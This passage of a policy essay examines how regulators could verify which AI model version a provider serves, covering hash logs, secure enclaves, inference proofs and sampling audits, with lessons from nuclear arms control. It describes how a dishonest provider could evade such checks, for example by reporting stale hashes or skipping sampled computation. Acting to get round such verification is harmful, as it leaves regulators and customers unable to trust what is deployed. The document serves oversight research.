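Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint, so anyone who saved a recent one would notice. A developer could still show one log to regulators and another to customers. To prevent this, independent parties have to compare the fingerprints they receive.

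Hashing the parts separately makes the declared reasons easier to check. In this invented log, four characters stand for each hash.

| Entry | Weights | System prompt | Tool software | Declared reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 7c1e | 09ab | 55d0 | Fully assessed release |
| 42 | 7c1e | 09ab | e3f2 | Repair to tool-call parser |
| 43 | b84d | 09ab | a917 | Repair to tool-call parser |

Entry 42 fits its label, but entry 43 doesn't, because the weights changed too. A regulator could ask about entry 43 without running any tests. The log would also supply the records that Abraham and Bucknall's component trigger requires, and extend them to cover the weights.

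Such a scheme would have helped xAI in May 2025, when someone changed Grok's system prompt without approval. The altered prompt would have had no entry in the log, so customers' software could have raised an alarm at once.

### Hashes that the host reports

Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the Scorecard, identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link of its kind in their sample. They write that evaluators who record the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-for-bit identical to the one they evaluated.

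A hash reported by the host doesn't by itself prove which model is being served. An evaluator can hash a file on a local disk but not the contents of somebody else's server memory, so a dishonest host could load new weights and keep reporting the old hash. Song makes the same objection to signed receipts, which are statements by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Even if the host is honest, the hash may be incomplete, since it won't cover weights or settings that the software downloads after it starts.

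Reported hashes are still useful because they reveal accidental changes by an honest host and let researchers request the same version again. They also make a lie easier to prove. A host that reports the hash of one model while serving another has made a precise false statement, which an employee or an auditor with access to the servers could expose. But customers need attestation or a mathematical proof to check the statement themselves.

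### Secure hardware

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. It hashes the code it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The code can then refuse to load any weights that don't match a published hash. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) lists Tinfoil's Modelwrap, a product that ties weights to an attestation in this way.

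The customer also has to know that the attested machine is the one that answers. Otherwise the provider could use one server with the declared model to produce attestations and send the requests to another. To prevent this, the enclave usually creates its own encryption key and includes it in the signed statement, so that only the attested machine can read requests encrypted with it.

Enclaves slow a model down only modestly and work with closed weights, so they are the most practical of the strong methods. But they require customers to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Song points out that customers then depend on the maker's root keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as timing. The protocols also work only on particular graphics chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

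NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it claims for its H100 chips, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. This exclusion matters more here than in ordinary cloud computing, where a bank renting an enclave, for example, mainly fears a rogue employee or another tenant. A customer who suspects a mislabelled update fears the provider itself, which may own the building and have months to work on the hardware. Enclaves therefore protect well against casual substitution and insiders, but less well against a determined company or government.

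Google DeepMind (2026) has described running evaluations in a GPU enclave to keep the testers' questions hidden from the model's owner. Such an enclave could also sign the hash of the model it tested. If the public servers later produced attestations with the same hash, outsiders could use the signatures to link the tested model to the public service without seeing the weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

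A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a particular computation produced a particular answer without revealing secrets such as the weights. The provider first publishes a commitment, a hash-like value that fixes the weights. It then attaches a proof to an answer, and anyone with the commitment, the question and the answer can check the proof without having to trust the hardware.

Checking can be much cheaper than repeating the computation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C. The checker can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

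A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications, and this check takes about 50 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, the check misses an error in C with a probability of at most 1/p, which is less than one in two billion for a prime of about 2.1 billion. Proof systems use more elaborate checks of this kind and connect them through every layer of the model.

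These proofs used to be far too slow. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimated that zkLLM (2024), the best-known early system for language models, would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

Anthropic's FlashProve, published on 2 November 2026, is much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. One H100 chip proved about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 to 21 seconds. Preparing the commitment took 39 minutes, and the same commitment could then serve about 16 million requests.

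Proving used about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared FlashProve with another system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At its measured rate, FlashProve would prove the same number in about nine seconds.

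FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, much less than many real conversations, and works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token. Its proofs also cover a version of the model that computes with whole numbers and always picks the highest-scoring token, whereas commercial services normally use floating-point numbers and choose tokens partly at random.

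That difference affects almost every answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary software matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that the top choices of the whole-number and 16-bit versions differed at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, a 100-token answer would match at every token less than once in a thousand times. For the proof to cover the model that customers use, a provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to all of them, and evaluators would have to test that version too.

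Solberg's own system, Sable, covers more of each answer, including random choices made from an agreed seed and the rule for when to stop. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds at a cost of 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal those of a closed model. Its whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B also ranked a different token first than the original did at 13.7% of positions.

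Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid whole-number versions. The provider's usual software runs unchanged and records intermediate results, and a background program later proves a random sample of the steps. If a share σ of the steps is wrong, k samples catch at least one with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the steps are wrong, a check of ten sampled steps misses every wrong one about once in a thousand attempts. A dishonest provider could generate many proofs and submit only one that passed, so Song uses 105 samples for each of three groups of steps.

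At the default setting, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Song chose this setting to catch providers that save money by running a cheaper model, so it might miss an update that retrained only a minority of the layers. Lowering the share that could be skipped to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation per proof. The prototype is also at an early stage, and one proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time.

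### Cheaper checks

Several methods avoid most of the computation but give less certainty. In TOPLOC, developed by Ong and colleagues at the company Prime Intellect, the provider saves a small summary of the model's internal activity. For every 32 new tokens, the provider encodes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer in 258 bytes. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model in one pass, which is faster than generating it, and compares the values.

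The values never match perfectly because of rounding. Computers store each number as a power of two, called the exponent, and a set of digits. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much. In honest runs on various chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 125 differed when the provider used another model, and at least 67 differed when a short hidden instruction to praise tacos was added.

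The method made no errors on the 400 prompts tested, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.7%. Saving the summary took 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and checking took 81 milliseconds.

Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning and minor changes to the prompt are significantly harder for TOPLOC to detect than a different model. They didn't measure how often it would miss these changes. TOPLOC is therefore most likely to miss the small updates that a developer could most plausibly call maintenance.

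*DiFR* (2025) describes a check in which the checker replays a request and compares the text. This works because the model's output is almost fully determined when the provider and the checker use the same random seed. The check distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. It needs no summary and adds no work for the provider, and anyone with a trusted copy of an open model can use it today.

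*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes checking a path through the network's neurons instead of the whole computation. For Llama-2-7B, committing to the computation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. However, the method gives a weaker guarantee and a larger proof, about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB.

| Method | Extra cost | What the checker relies on | Main gap for detecting updates |
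|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | Modest slowdown | The chip maker | The provider may attack its own machines |
| FlashProve | 72–94 times the GPU time | A published commitment | Whole-number model, up to 1,024 tokens |
| Sable | 41–50 times the computing time | A published commitment | Leaks closed weights |
| TOPLOC | 0.26 ms per token | A copy of the weights | Slight fine-tuning may pass |
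| DiFR | None for the provider | A copy of the weights and the seed | Customers can't replay closed models |

TOPLOC and DiFR don't suit customers of closed models, who have no weights to compare. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, notes that zkLLM and TOPLOC also need the provider's cooperation.

An evaluator working inside the company could use TOPLOC or DiFR. METR, for example, could send requests to Anthropic's public service as an ordinary customer, save the answers, and replay them on the assessed weights at Anthropic's offices. Anthropic would have to supply the hidden system prompt and the random seeds, but the weights would stay on its machines.

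### How many answers need a proof

The high cost of zero-knowledge proofs is less of an obstacle to detecting updates than it first appears. An update normally replaces the model for everyone, so a handful of proofs would expose it. If the provider sent only 1% of requests to the new version, 300 randomly chosen proofs would catch it with a probability of about 95%:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

At Sable's price, 300 proofs for requests of 4,096 tokens would cost about $19. If FlashProve's 72-fold overhead applied to ordinary traffic, proving one request in a thousand would increase GPU use by about 7%. The provider must not know which answers it will have to prove until it has sent them. Otherwise, it could generate those with the old version and the rest with the new one.

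*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, states that proving which model version is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proof would also benefit developers by revealing tampering by insiders.

UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy FlashProve. Before it could be used, laboratories would have to publish a fingerprint of every model they release. They could start now, since publishing a hash takes almost no effort and would give later evaluators and auditors something to compare against.

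### What a valid proof leaves open

None of these methods measures capability. A valid proof can show that a version changed, but not whether the change was harmless. Correcting a typo in a system prompt changes the prompt's hash as completely as a month of training on hacking tasks changes the hash of the weights.

A matching proof is more informative because it rules out any gain from the parts it covers, but those parts may not be the whole product. FlashProve's commitment fixes the weights, so its proofs would remain valid after a gain from the harness, like GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. To catch such gains, a scheme has to hash the surrounding software too, as Song's does in part.

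Covering more parts also adds entries to the log. A provider that adjusts its filters every day would publish hundreds of new hashes a year, most of them for trivial changes. A model that learned continuously from its users would need a new hash whenever its weights changed. The declared reasons would help regulators sort these entries, but the developer writes those reasons and could easily enter false ones.

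The log should therefore determine which versions may rely on an existing evaluation. A version could keep its evaluation as long as its hash stayed the same. If the hash changed, the evaluation would not apply until someone had compared the new version with the last fully assessed one, though urgent patches could be released before that comparison. The comparison might take an hour for a new filter, but new weights would need the capability tests, whatever reason the developer had given for changing them.

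## How arms control has separated maintenance from upgrades

A public log of hashes would show that a developer had changed a model, and capability tests could show how much better the new version was, but somebody would still have to decide whether the change counted as maintenance. Governments have had the same problem with nuclear weapons for more than fifty years. Missiles and warheads age, so no state will sign a treaty that stops it from repairing and replacing them, and the replacement is often better than the original. Treaty drafters have therefore had to define how much better a replacement may be, and each side has had to find ways to check what the other built.

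### The parts of a verification regime

New START, a treaty that took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It provided for 18 inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year and notifications of launches, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Treaties of this kind draw on seven tools:

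- In declarations, each side lists its weapons and says where it keeps them.
- A baseline inspection checks the first declaration. START I, the 1991 treaty that came before New START, scheduled these visits for soon after it took effect.
- Notifications report changes between declarations, such as a missile moving to another base.
- Unique identifiers are serial numbers that inspectors can read off a missile and look up in the declaration.
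- Routine inspections are short-notice visits to declared sites.
- Challenge inspections are visits to places that one side suspects and the other has not declared. New START did not provide for them, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does.
- National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts. Many treaties between Washington and Moscow forbid interfering with them.

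Because each missile had its own identifier, 18 inspections a year could help verify hundreds of missiles. An inspector who found one missile whose number was missing from the declaration would have evidence of a violation without seeing the others. A public log of model hashes would work the same way, because a single served version missing from the log would be enough to start an inquiry.

On paper, New START was one of the strongest arms control regimes ever negotiated. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the number of checks, the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The researchers chose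 the weights themselves, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap between the top and the bottom is wide.

New START's verification had stopped working years before the treaty ended. A fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, says the United States had found Russia noncompliant since 2022 because it refused inspections. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but promised to stay within the central limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says Russia stopped sending data, notifications and missile test information, and the United States responded in kind. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving neither country with a legally binding limit on deployed strategic weapons. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that Washington had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits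 informally.

Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores of the US-Soviet treaties to politics more than to the danger of the weapons, because each side could demand strict checks from the other. New START's end fits that explanation, since its inspectors depended on both governments' consent. Outside evaluators at an AI company similarly depend on the company's consent.

### The 5% rule in SALT II

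The first US-Soviet agreement on offensive missiles, SALT I in 1972, simply said that "modernization and replacement" of missiles and launchers "may be undertaken", as the text in the National Academies' *SALT I Interim Agreement* shows. SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, put numbers on this permission. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). An ICBM counted as a new type if it differed from every ICBM tested by 1 May 1979 in any of these respects:

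- the number of stages;
- the type of fuel, liquid or solid, in any stage;
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5%.

Throw-weight is the weight that a missile can send towards its targets. It includes the re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads down through the atmosphere, the devices that aim and release them, and decoys. For each of the four measured quantities, the test was

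|x_new − x_old| / x_old > 0.05

A change of more than 5% in any one respect was enough, even if the other changes were small. The rule also covered most reductions, although a missile could become lighter if it carried fewer warheads or decoys.

The drafters fixed their baselines by date. Either side could enlarge a missile silo by up to 32% of its original volume when modernising it, and the treaty defined that volume as the one on 26 May 1972 or, if later, on the day the silo entered service. Without a fixed date, a government could have enlarged a silo by 30% three times, calling each step permitted modernisation, and ended with 2.2 times the original volume.

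Each side could adjust the design of its one new type until the 25th test launch, or until the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. After that, the type's measurements had to stay within 5% of the values reached by then, and each side had to notify the other promptly of the cutoff date. Arms undergoing "overhaul, repair, modernization, or conversion" also remained under the treaty's limits, so a government couldn't remove a weapon from the count by sending it for repair.

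The rule did not cover accuracy, which matters greatly for destroying a protected target. Ralph Earle, who led the American team at the end of the talks, later called the restriction only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986).

### The SS-25 dispute

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a missile with several warheads, and told the United States that this was its permitted new type. Early in 1983 it began testing a second missile, the single-warhead SS-25. The Soviet Union described it as a modernised SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s, but the United States called it a second new type and therefore a violation.

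Throw-weight was the main point of disagreement. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the SS-25's was 50% greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. A 1985 press report, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, put the American estimate for the SS-13 at half that for the SS-25, which would make the difference 100%. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

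Both errors would have had to be substantial. To illustrate with invented figures, estimates of 600 kg for the SS-13 and 900 kg for the SS-25 would give the 50% difference. If the true figures were 750 kg and 785 kg, the difference would be 4.7% and the SS-25 would be legal. The first estimate would then have been 20% too low and the second about 15% too high.

The United States could not weigh either missile. It watched Soviet test flights from a distance and intercepted telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers. The Soviet Union encoded much of this telemetry, and the Washington Post reported that the coding was heaviest on the SS-25. SALT II banned coding only if it impeded verification. Miller (1985) explained in *SALT Shakers* that both governments wanted to keep their own right to encode, and that a more specific ban would have revealed what American listening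 posts could pick up.

*Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz, 1985) describes a secret 1984 US report that said coding had prevented the United States from identifying the characteristics of new and modernised Soviet missiles. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) nevertheless called the evidence from nearly three years of tests "convincing". Later flights may have supplied the missing information, but the measurements stayed secret, so outsiders couldn't check.

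Uncertainty about the old missile, the SS-13, was just as damaging. Miller, who taught defence studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noted that the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-13 only in limited numbers and that American intelligence on it was reportedly weaker than on later missiles. Any error in the estimate of its throw-weight would distort the calculated percentage difference, however closely the Americans watched the SS-25.

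The White House also argued that if the SS-25 really was an SS-13, it broke a different SALT II rule. The treaty forbade testing an existing type of missile with a single re-entry vehicle that weighed less than half the missile's throw-weight, since the spare capacity could carry more warheads later. Both charges depended on the same disputed estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight. A lower figure would have weakened both, because it would have brought the missile closer to the SS-13 and made the re-entry vehicle a larger share of the throw-weight.

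The United States and the Soviet Union had a joint body for such disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission. In the 1970s, Moscow had used its own information to convince Washington that some suspicious new silos did not contain missiles. This time, Miller wrote, Moscow would not discuss compliance with SALT II because the US Senate had never ratified the treaty. The White House, however, reported extensive exchanges through the commission and other channels. It found the Soviet explanations insufficient, and nobody had the authority to decide between the two governments.

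Independent analysts disagreed about what had gone wrong. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported a view that the treaty defined a new type imprecisely and so left a loophole, whereas Miller thought the treaty was clear and the problem was unclear evidence. The treaty's text supports Miller, because it gives a percentage and specifies what to weigh. In *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), the Federation of American Scientists accused the Soviet Union of exploiting loopholes but judged that few, if any, of the American charges could be proven. It also thought little was at stake, since SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985 and a violation would bring the second missile forward by only a few years.

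The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25 anyway. By June 1986 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, counted 72 of them and called each one a violation. President Reagan cited Soviet noncompliance when he announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits.

START I later addressed some of these problems. The memorandum attached to the treaty listed the technical characteristics of existing missiles, which both sides had to exchange before signing, as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains. The *START Treaty Throw-Weight Protocol* required two test flights, announced in advance, for each new type. If the sides disputed a missile's throw-weight, a value stated in a formal notification applied until a joint commission resolved the dispute. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the former negotiator Edward Rowny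 recalls that shortly before the treaty was completed, the Soviet side was still refusing to exchange telemetry or to let throw-weight help define a new type.

### A new fuze for the W76 warhead

The W76, carried on submarine-launched Trident II missiles, is the most numerous warhead in the American stockpile. From 2008 to 2019 the United States refurbished these warheads to keep them in service until at least 2040. The refurbished version, the W76-1, has a new arming, fuzing and firing system. Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol (2017) argued in *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* that this system had roughly tripled the warhead's power against protected targets such as missile silos.

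A Trident II warhead typically lands within about 100 metres of its aim point half the time. To destroy the hardest Russian silos, a 100-kiloton warhead exploding on the ground has to be about that close. It can also destroy a silo by exploding above it, anywhere inside a dome-shaped region. The old fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead on course to land slightly too far away could fly through the dome without exploding. The new fuze works as follows:

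1. It measures the warhead's altitude 60 to 80 kilometres up, before the air has slowed it much.
2. It compares this with the altitude expected for a perfect shot. A warhead that is too high will overshoot.
3. It chooses a burst height that makes the warhead explode while it is inside the dome.

Aiming slightly beyond the silo improves the odds, because warheads that would overfly it then pass through the dome.

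Kristensen and colleagues calculated that one warhead with the new fuze has an 86% chance of destroying a silo of the hardest kind, about the same as three warheads with the old fuze. That implies a chance of about 48% for each old warhead:

1 − (1 − 0.48)³ ≈ 0.86

The claim that killing power tripled therefore refers to the number of warheads needed for the same result. A single warhead's chance of success rose by a factor of 1.8. Against less protected targets, it rose from 83% to 99%. The fuze would make little difference against a city.

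The gain is larger when planners want to destroy every silo. Russia had 136 silo-based missiles at the time, and Kristensen and colleagues assigned two warheads to each. If every missile works and the misses are independent, about 37 silos would survive an attack with the old fuze (136 × 0.52²) and about 3 would survive an attack with the new one (136 × 0.14²). Missiles sometimes fail, so more would survive in either case.

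The US government denied that it had created a new capability, which would have gone against its own 2010 policy. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) quotes a fact sheet from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, saying that the programme "does not provide new military capabilities". The NNSA declined to comment on the article by Kristensen and colleagues, but a source there said the agency stood by the fact sheet. Britain's defence ministry, which uses the same fuzing system, said the system replaced one that was becoming obsolete and that the warhead's destructive power was unchanged.

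These statements can all be true in a narrow sense. The explosive yield did not rise, the missile became no more accurate, and the navy already had a larger warhead, the W88, that could destroy silos. If "new capability" means something the whole submarine force couldn't do before, the W76-1 did not add one. This argument is a reconstruction, because the NNSA did not make it in its replies to Physics Today. The fuze clearly did add to what the W76 itself can do. A US defence budget document for 2016 credited the new fuze with "an efficient hard target kill capability". In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the navy's missile programme, wrote that changing the fuze alone would bring a significant improvement.

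Kristensen and colleagues' technical argument is therefore stronger than the agency's denial. Their warning that Russia would see the fuze as preparation for a surprise attack is more speculative, because it depends on how Russian planners think.

New START limited the number of warheads and launchers. A new fuze changes neither number, so the treaty did not forbid this upgrade and could not have exposed it. Kristensen and colleagues found the evidence in official plans, a partly declassified stockpile document and the admiral's article. Their investigation depended on records of what the engineers had meant to achieve, as an audit of an AI update does.

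### Design changes at nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a rule for plant changes that might look like ordinary engineering. The agency checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. Its inspectors plan their checks around each plant's design, so a new pipe or an extra door could create a route that their cameras don't cover.

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, a state must give the agency design information for each plant. It must also report any safeguards-relevant modification early enough for the agency to adjust its checks. Inspectors can then visit and compare the plant with the documents. For new plants, the original rule required the information no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since the 1990s, the agency has asked states to provide it as soon as they decide to build.

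Iran's case shows why the date matters. In 2007 Iran announced that it would return to the older rule, and in 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant already under construction near Qom. Iran maintained that it had given notice early enough, but the IAEA replied that a state could not change the rule on its own.

The state still judges first whether a modification is relevant to safeguards, much as an AI developer judges whether a change is "material". But the duty to report begins before the work is finished, when the agency can still ask questions and inspectors can see what the builders are doing. A comparable rule for AI would require notice when a company approves the training for an update. The EU's Code of Practice only requires the company to get its report to the regulator within days of internally approving the finished assessment.

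### What carries over to AI updates

The SS-25 dispute is a strong argument for measuring the baseline before anyone needs it. Nobody can keep a 1960s missile in its original condition for decades, but a stored copy of a model's weights stays identical for as long as somebody preserves it. If an institute can run the old and new versions side by side, the two parties don't have to argue about an old estimate.

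SALT II's 5% rule also suggests how to write a capability threshold. If a five-point gain on any one family of dangerous tasks triggers a review, a developer cannot avoid the review by offsetting a gain in hacking with a loss in chemistry. Under another useful rule, once a country had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as holding one, whatever it actually held. The equivalent for AI would be to credit a model version with the best score that any competent tester had obtained, even if the company served it with a weaker scaffold.

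The W76 case shows the risk of monitoring something easy to count instead of the capability itself. A hash of a model's weights, like a count of warheads, can stay the same while a change to another component makes the system much more effective.

Missile treaties were also easier to verify because missiles face physical constraints that software lacks. For thirteen years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes this as the normal form of verification between two nuclear powers. Inspectors have no equivalent place to watch for changes to an AI model, because its developer can copy the weights at almost no cost, replace them on servers around the world in minutes and do the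 same again next week. A company can also test a model in private, whereas missile designers need test flights that other countries can watch.

A missile's serial number identifies one object, while a hash of a model's weights identifies a version that may be running in many places. But a hash is better at revealing changes, because any change to the weights produces a new hash, whereas a workshop can change what is inside a missile without changing its serial number. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposed using hashes after an inspection of a military system to give inspectors a record of the software they had approved.

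Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe further differences between inspecting AI and inspecting nuclear or chemical weapons. The same AI chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of looking for a banned substance. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. A developer that released an update every week would release 26 to 104 of them in one cycle.

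Their study also examined who does the inspecting, using 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and inspectors came from an institution in 4.9%. Treaties with many members used institutional inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often. All ten clauses protecting national technical means and all seven bans on concealment came from two-party treaties.

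These counts come from a project that began at a two-day research event. They cover what negotiators wrote down and don't show which arrangement catches more cheating. They suggest that an institution with continuous monitoring would handle frequent software updates better than one that relied on occasional visits. Remote monitoring could record every new hash as it appeared, and inspectors could visit when a hash didn't match the reason declared for it.

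### How much verification is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

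The choice between three and seven inspections a year was mainly a political judgement about how much doubt and how much spying each government would accept. Neither number came from a calculation of how many inspections would catch a cheat. If 100 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would find it 3% of the time and seven would find it 7% of the time. Better seismic data would improve those odds by pointing inspectors to the most suspicious tremors.

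Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification to show how domestic opponents of a treaty can exploit this kind of doubt. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though nobody knew how practical this was. Opponents of a test ban could treat any remaining chance of evasion as proof that the whole treaty was unverifiable. The same could happen with AI updates, because no capability test can rule out every possible gain.

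Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, offered a more practical standard, which Mittelsteadt quotes. Verification is effective if it would reveal any "militarily significant" violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Small violations may go undetected for a while under this standard.

For a series of updates, the standard can be written as

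t_detect + t_respond < t_benefit

where the three terms are the time needed to find the violation, the time needed to act on it, and the time before the violator gains an important advantage. Suppose that a gain of 15 points on hacking tasks would be serious and a developer adds 3 points a month. Reaching 15 points takes five months. If an institute compares the model with a fixed baseline every three months, needs half a month to run the tests and another month to get a response, the total is four and a half months, which is just soon enough. If a single update adds all 15 points the day after a check, the public could have the stronger model for more than four months before anybody stopped it.

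This standard therefore supports different schedules for different risks. Quarterly checks may be enough for skills that improve gradually. A model close to a threshold for dangerous capabilities needs a comparison before each release, especially if outsiders could copy its weights, because the company cannot withdraw those copies.

### Inspecting a sample of updates

Few regulators could fully test every update, but they could inspect a random sample. In the earlier example, a developer mislabelled 5 of its 100 updates in a year and an auditor examined 20 at random. The first of the 5 has an 80 in 100 chance of escaping the sample. If it escapes, the second has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on. The chance that all five escape is

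(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

which leaves the 68% chance of selecting at least one. Selecting a mislabelled update doesn't guarantee that the auditor's test will expose it, however. If the test detects a mislabelled update with probability d, each of the five has a chance of about 0.2 × d of both entering the sample and failing the test. The chance of catching at least one is then approximately

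1 − (1 − 0.2d)⁵

The table gives the exact results. Its last two rows use the chances of detecting a 3-point gain in the earlier 500-task example, first with results paired by task and then with independent runs.

| Chance that the test exposes a mislabelled update | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|
| 100% | 68% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 56% | 45% |
| 16% | 15% |

Sampling loses most of its value when the test is poor. If runs are independent, an auditor who used such a test on all 100 updates would have only a 58% chance of catching at least one of the five. An auditor with a perfect test would have a better chance after examining 20.

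Testing can also lead auditors to accuse honest developers. A sample of 20 would contain about 19 correctly labelled updates. If the test wrongly flags 5% of those and detects 80% of mislabelled updates, the auditor should expect about one false accusation a year and 0.8 correct ones, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong. Repeating the test on fresh tasks after each alarm would reduce false accusations to about one every twenty years, if the two results are independent. The chance of catching at least one of the five mislabelled updates would fall from 59% to 50%.

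Random sampling works best against a developer that habitually mislabels updates. With 20 inspections a year, an auditor would have only a 3% chance of sampling no mislabelled updates over three years of the same behaviour. But Nitze's standard requires detection in time, and three years is a long time in AI. If a developer hides a single important upgrade among 100 updates, 20 random inspections have only a 20% chance of including it, and the auditor would need 95 inspections for a 95% chance.

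An auditor can improve these odds by using the log of hashes to see which updates changed the weights. If only 10 of the 100 did, the auditor could test all 10 and choose the other 10 inspections at random from the remaining 90 updates. The sample would then certainly include a hidden upgrade that involved new training. An upgrade that changed only the scaffold would have an 11% chance of being included, so an auditor worried about scaffolds should give scaffold updates priority too.

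## Monitoring the training behind an update under an international agreement

Inspectors who can test only some updates would like to know which ones involved substantial training. Training needs chips and electricity, and other governments can partly observe the use of both, so a state might detect an upgrade without testing the model. This method works better for large new models than for updates, because an update can add capability with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original.

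### Training compute

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the unit that the EU and California use to decide which models their rules cover. For a language model, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Reading a token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 170 billion tokens therefore needs about 10²³ FLOP.

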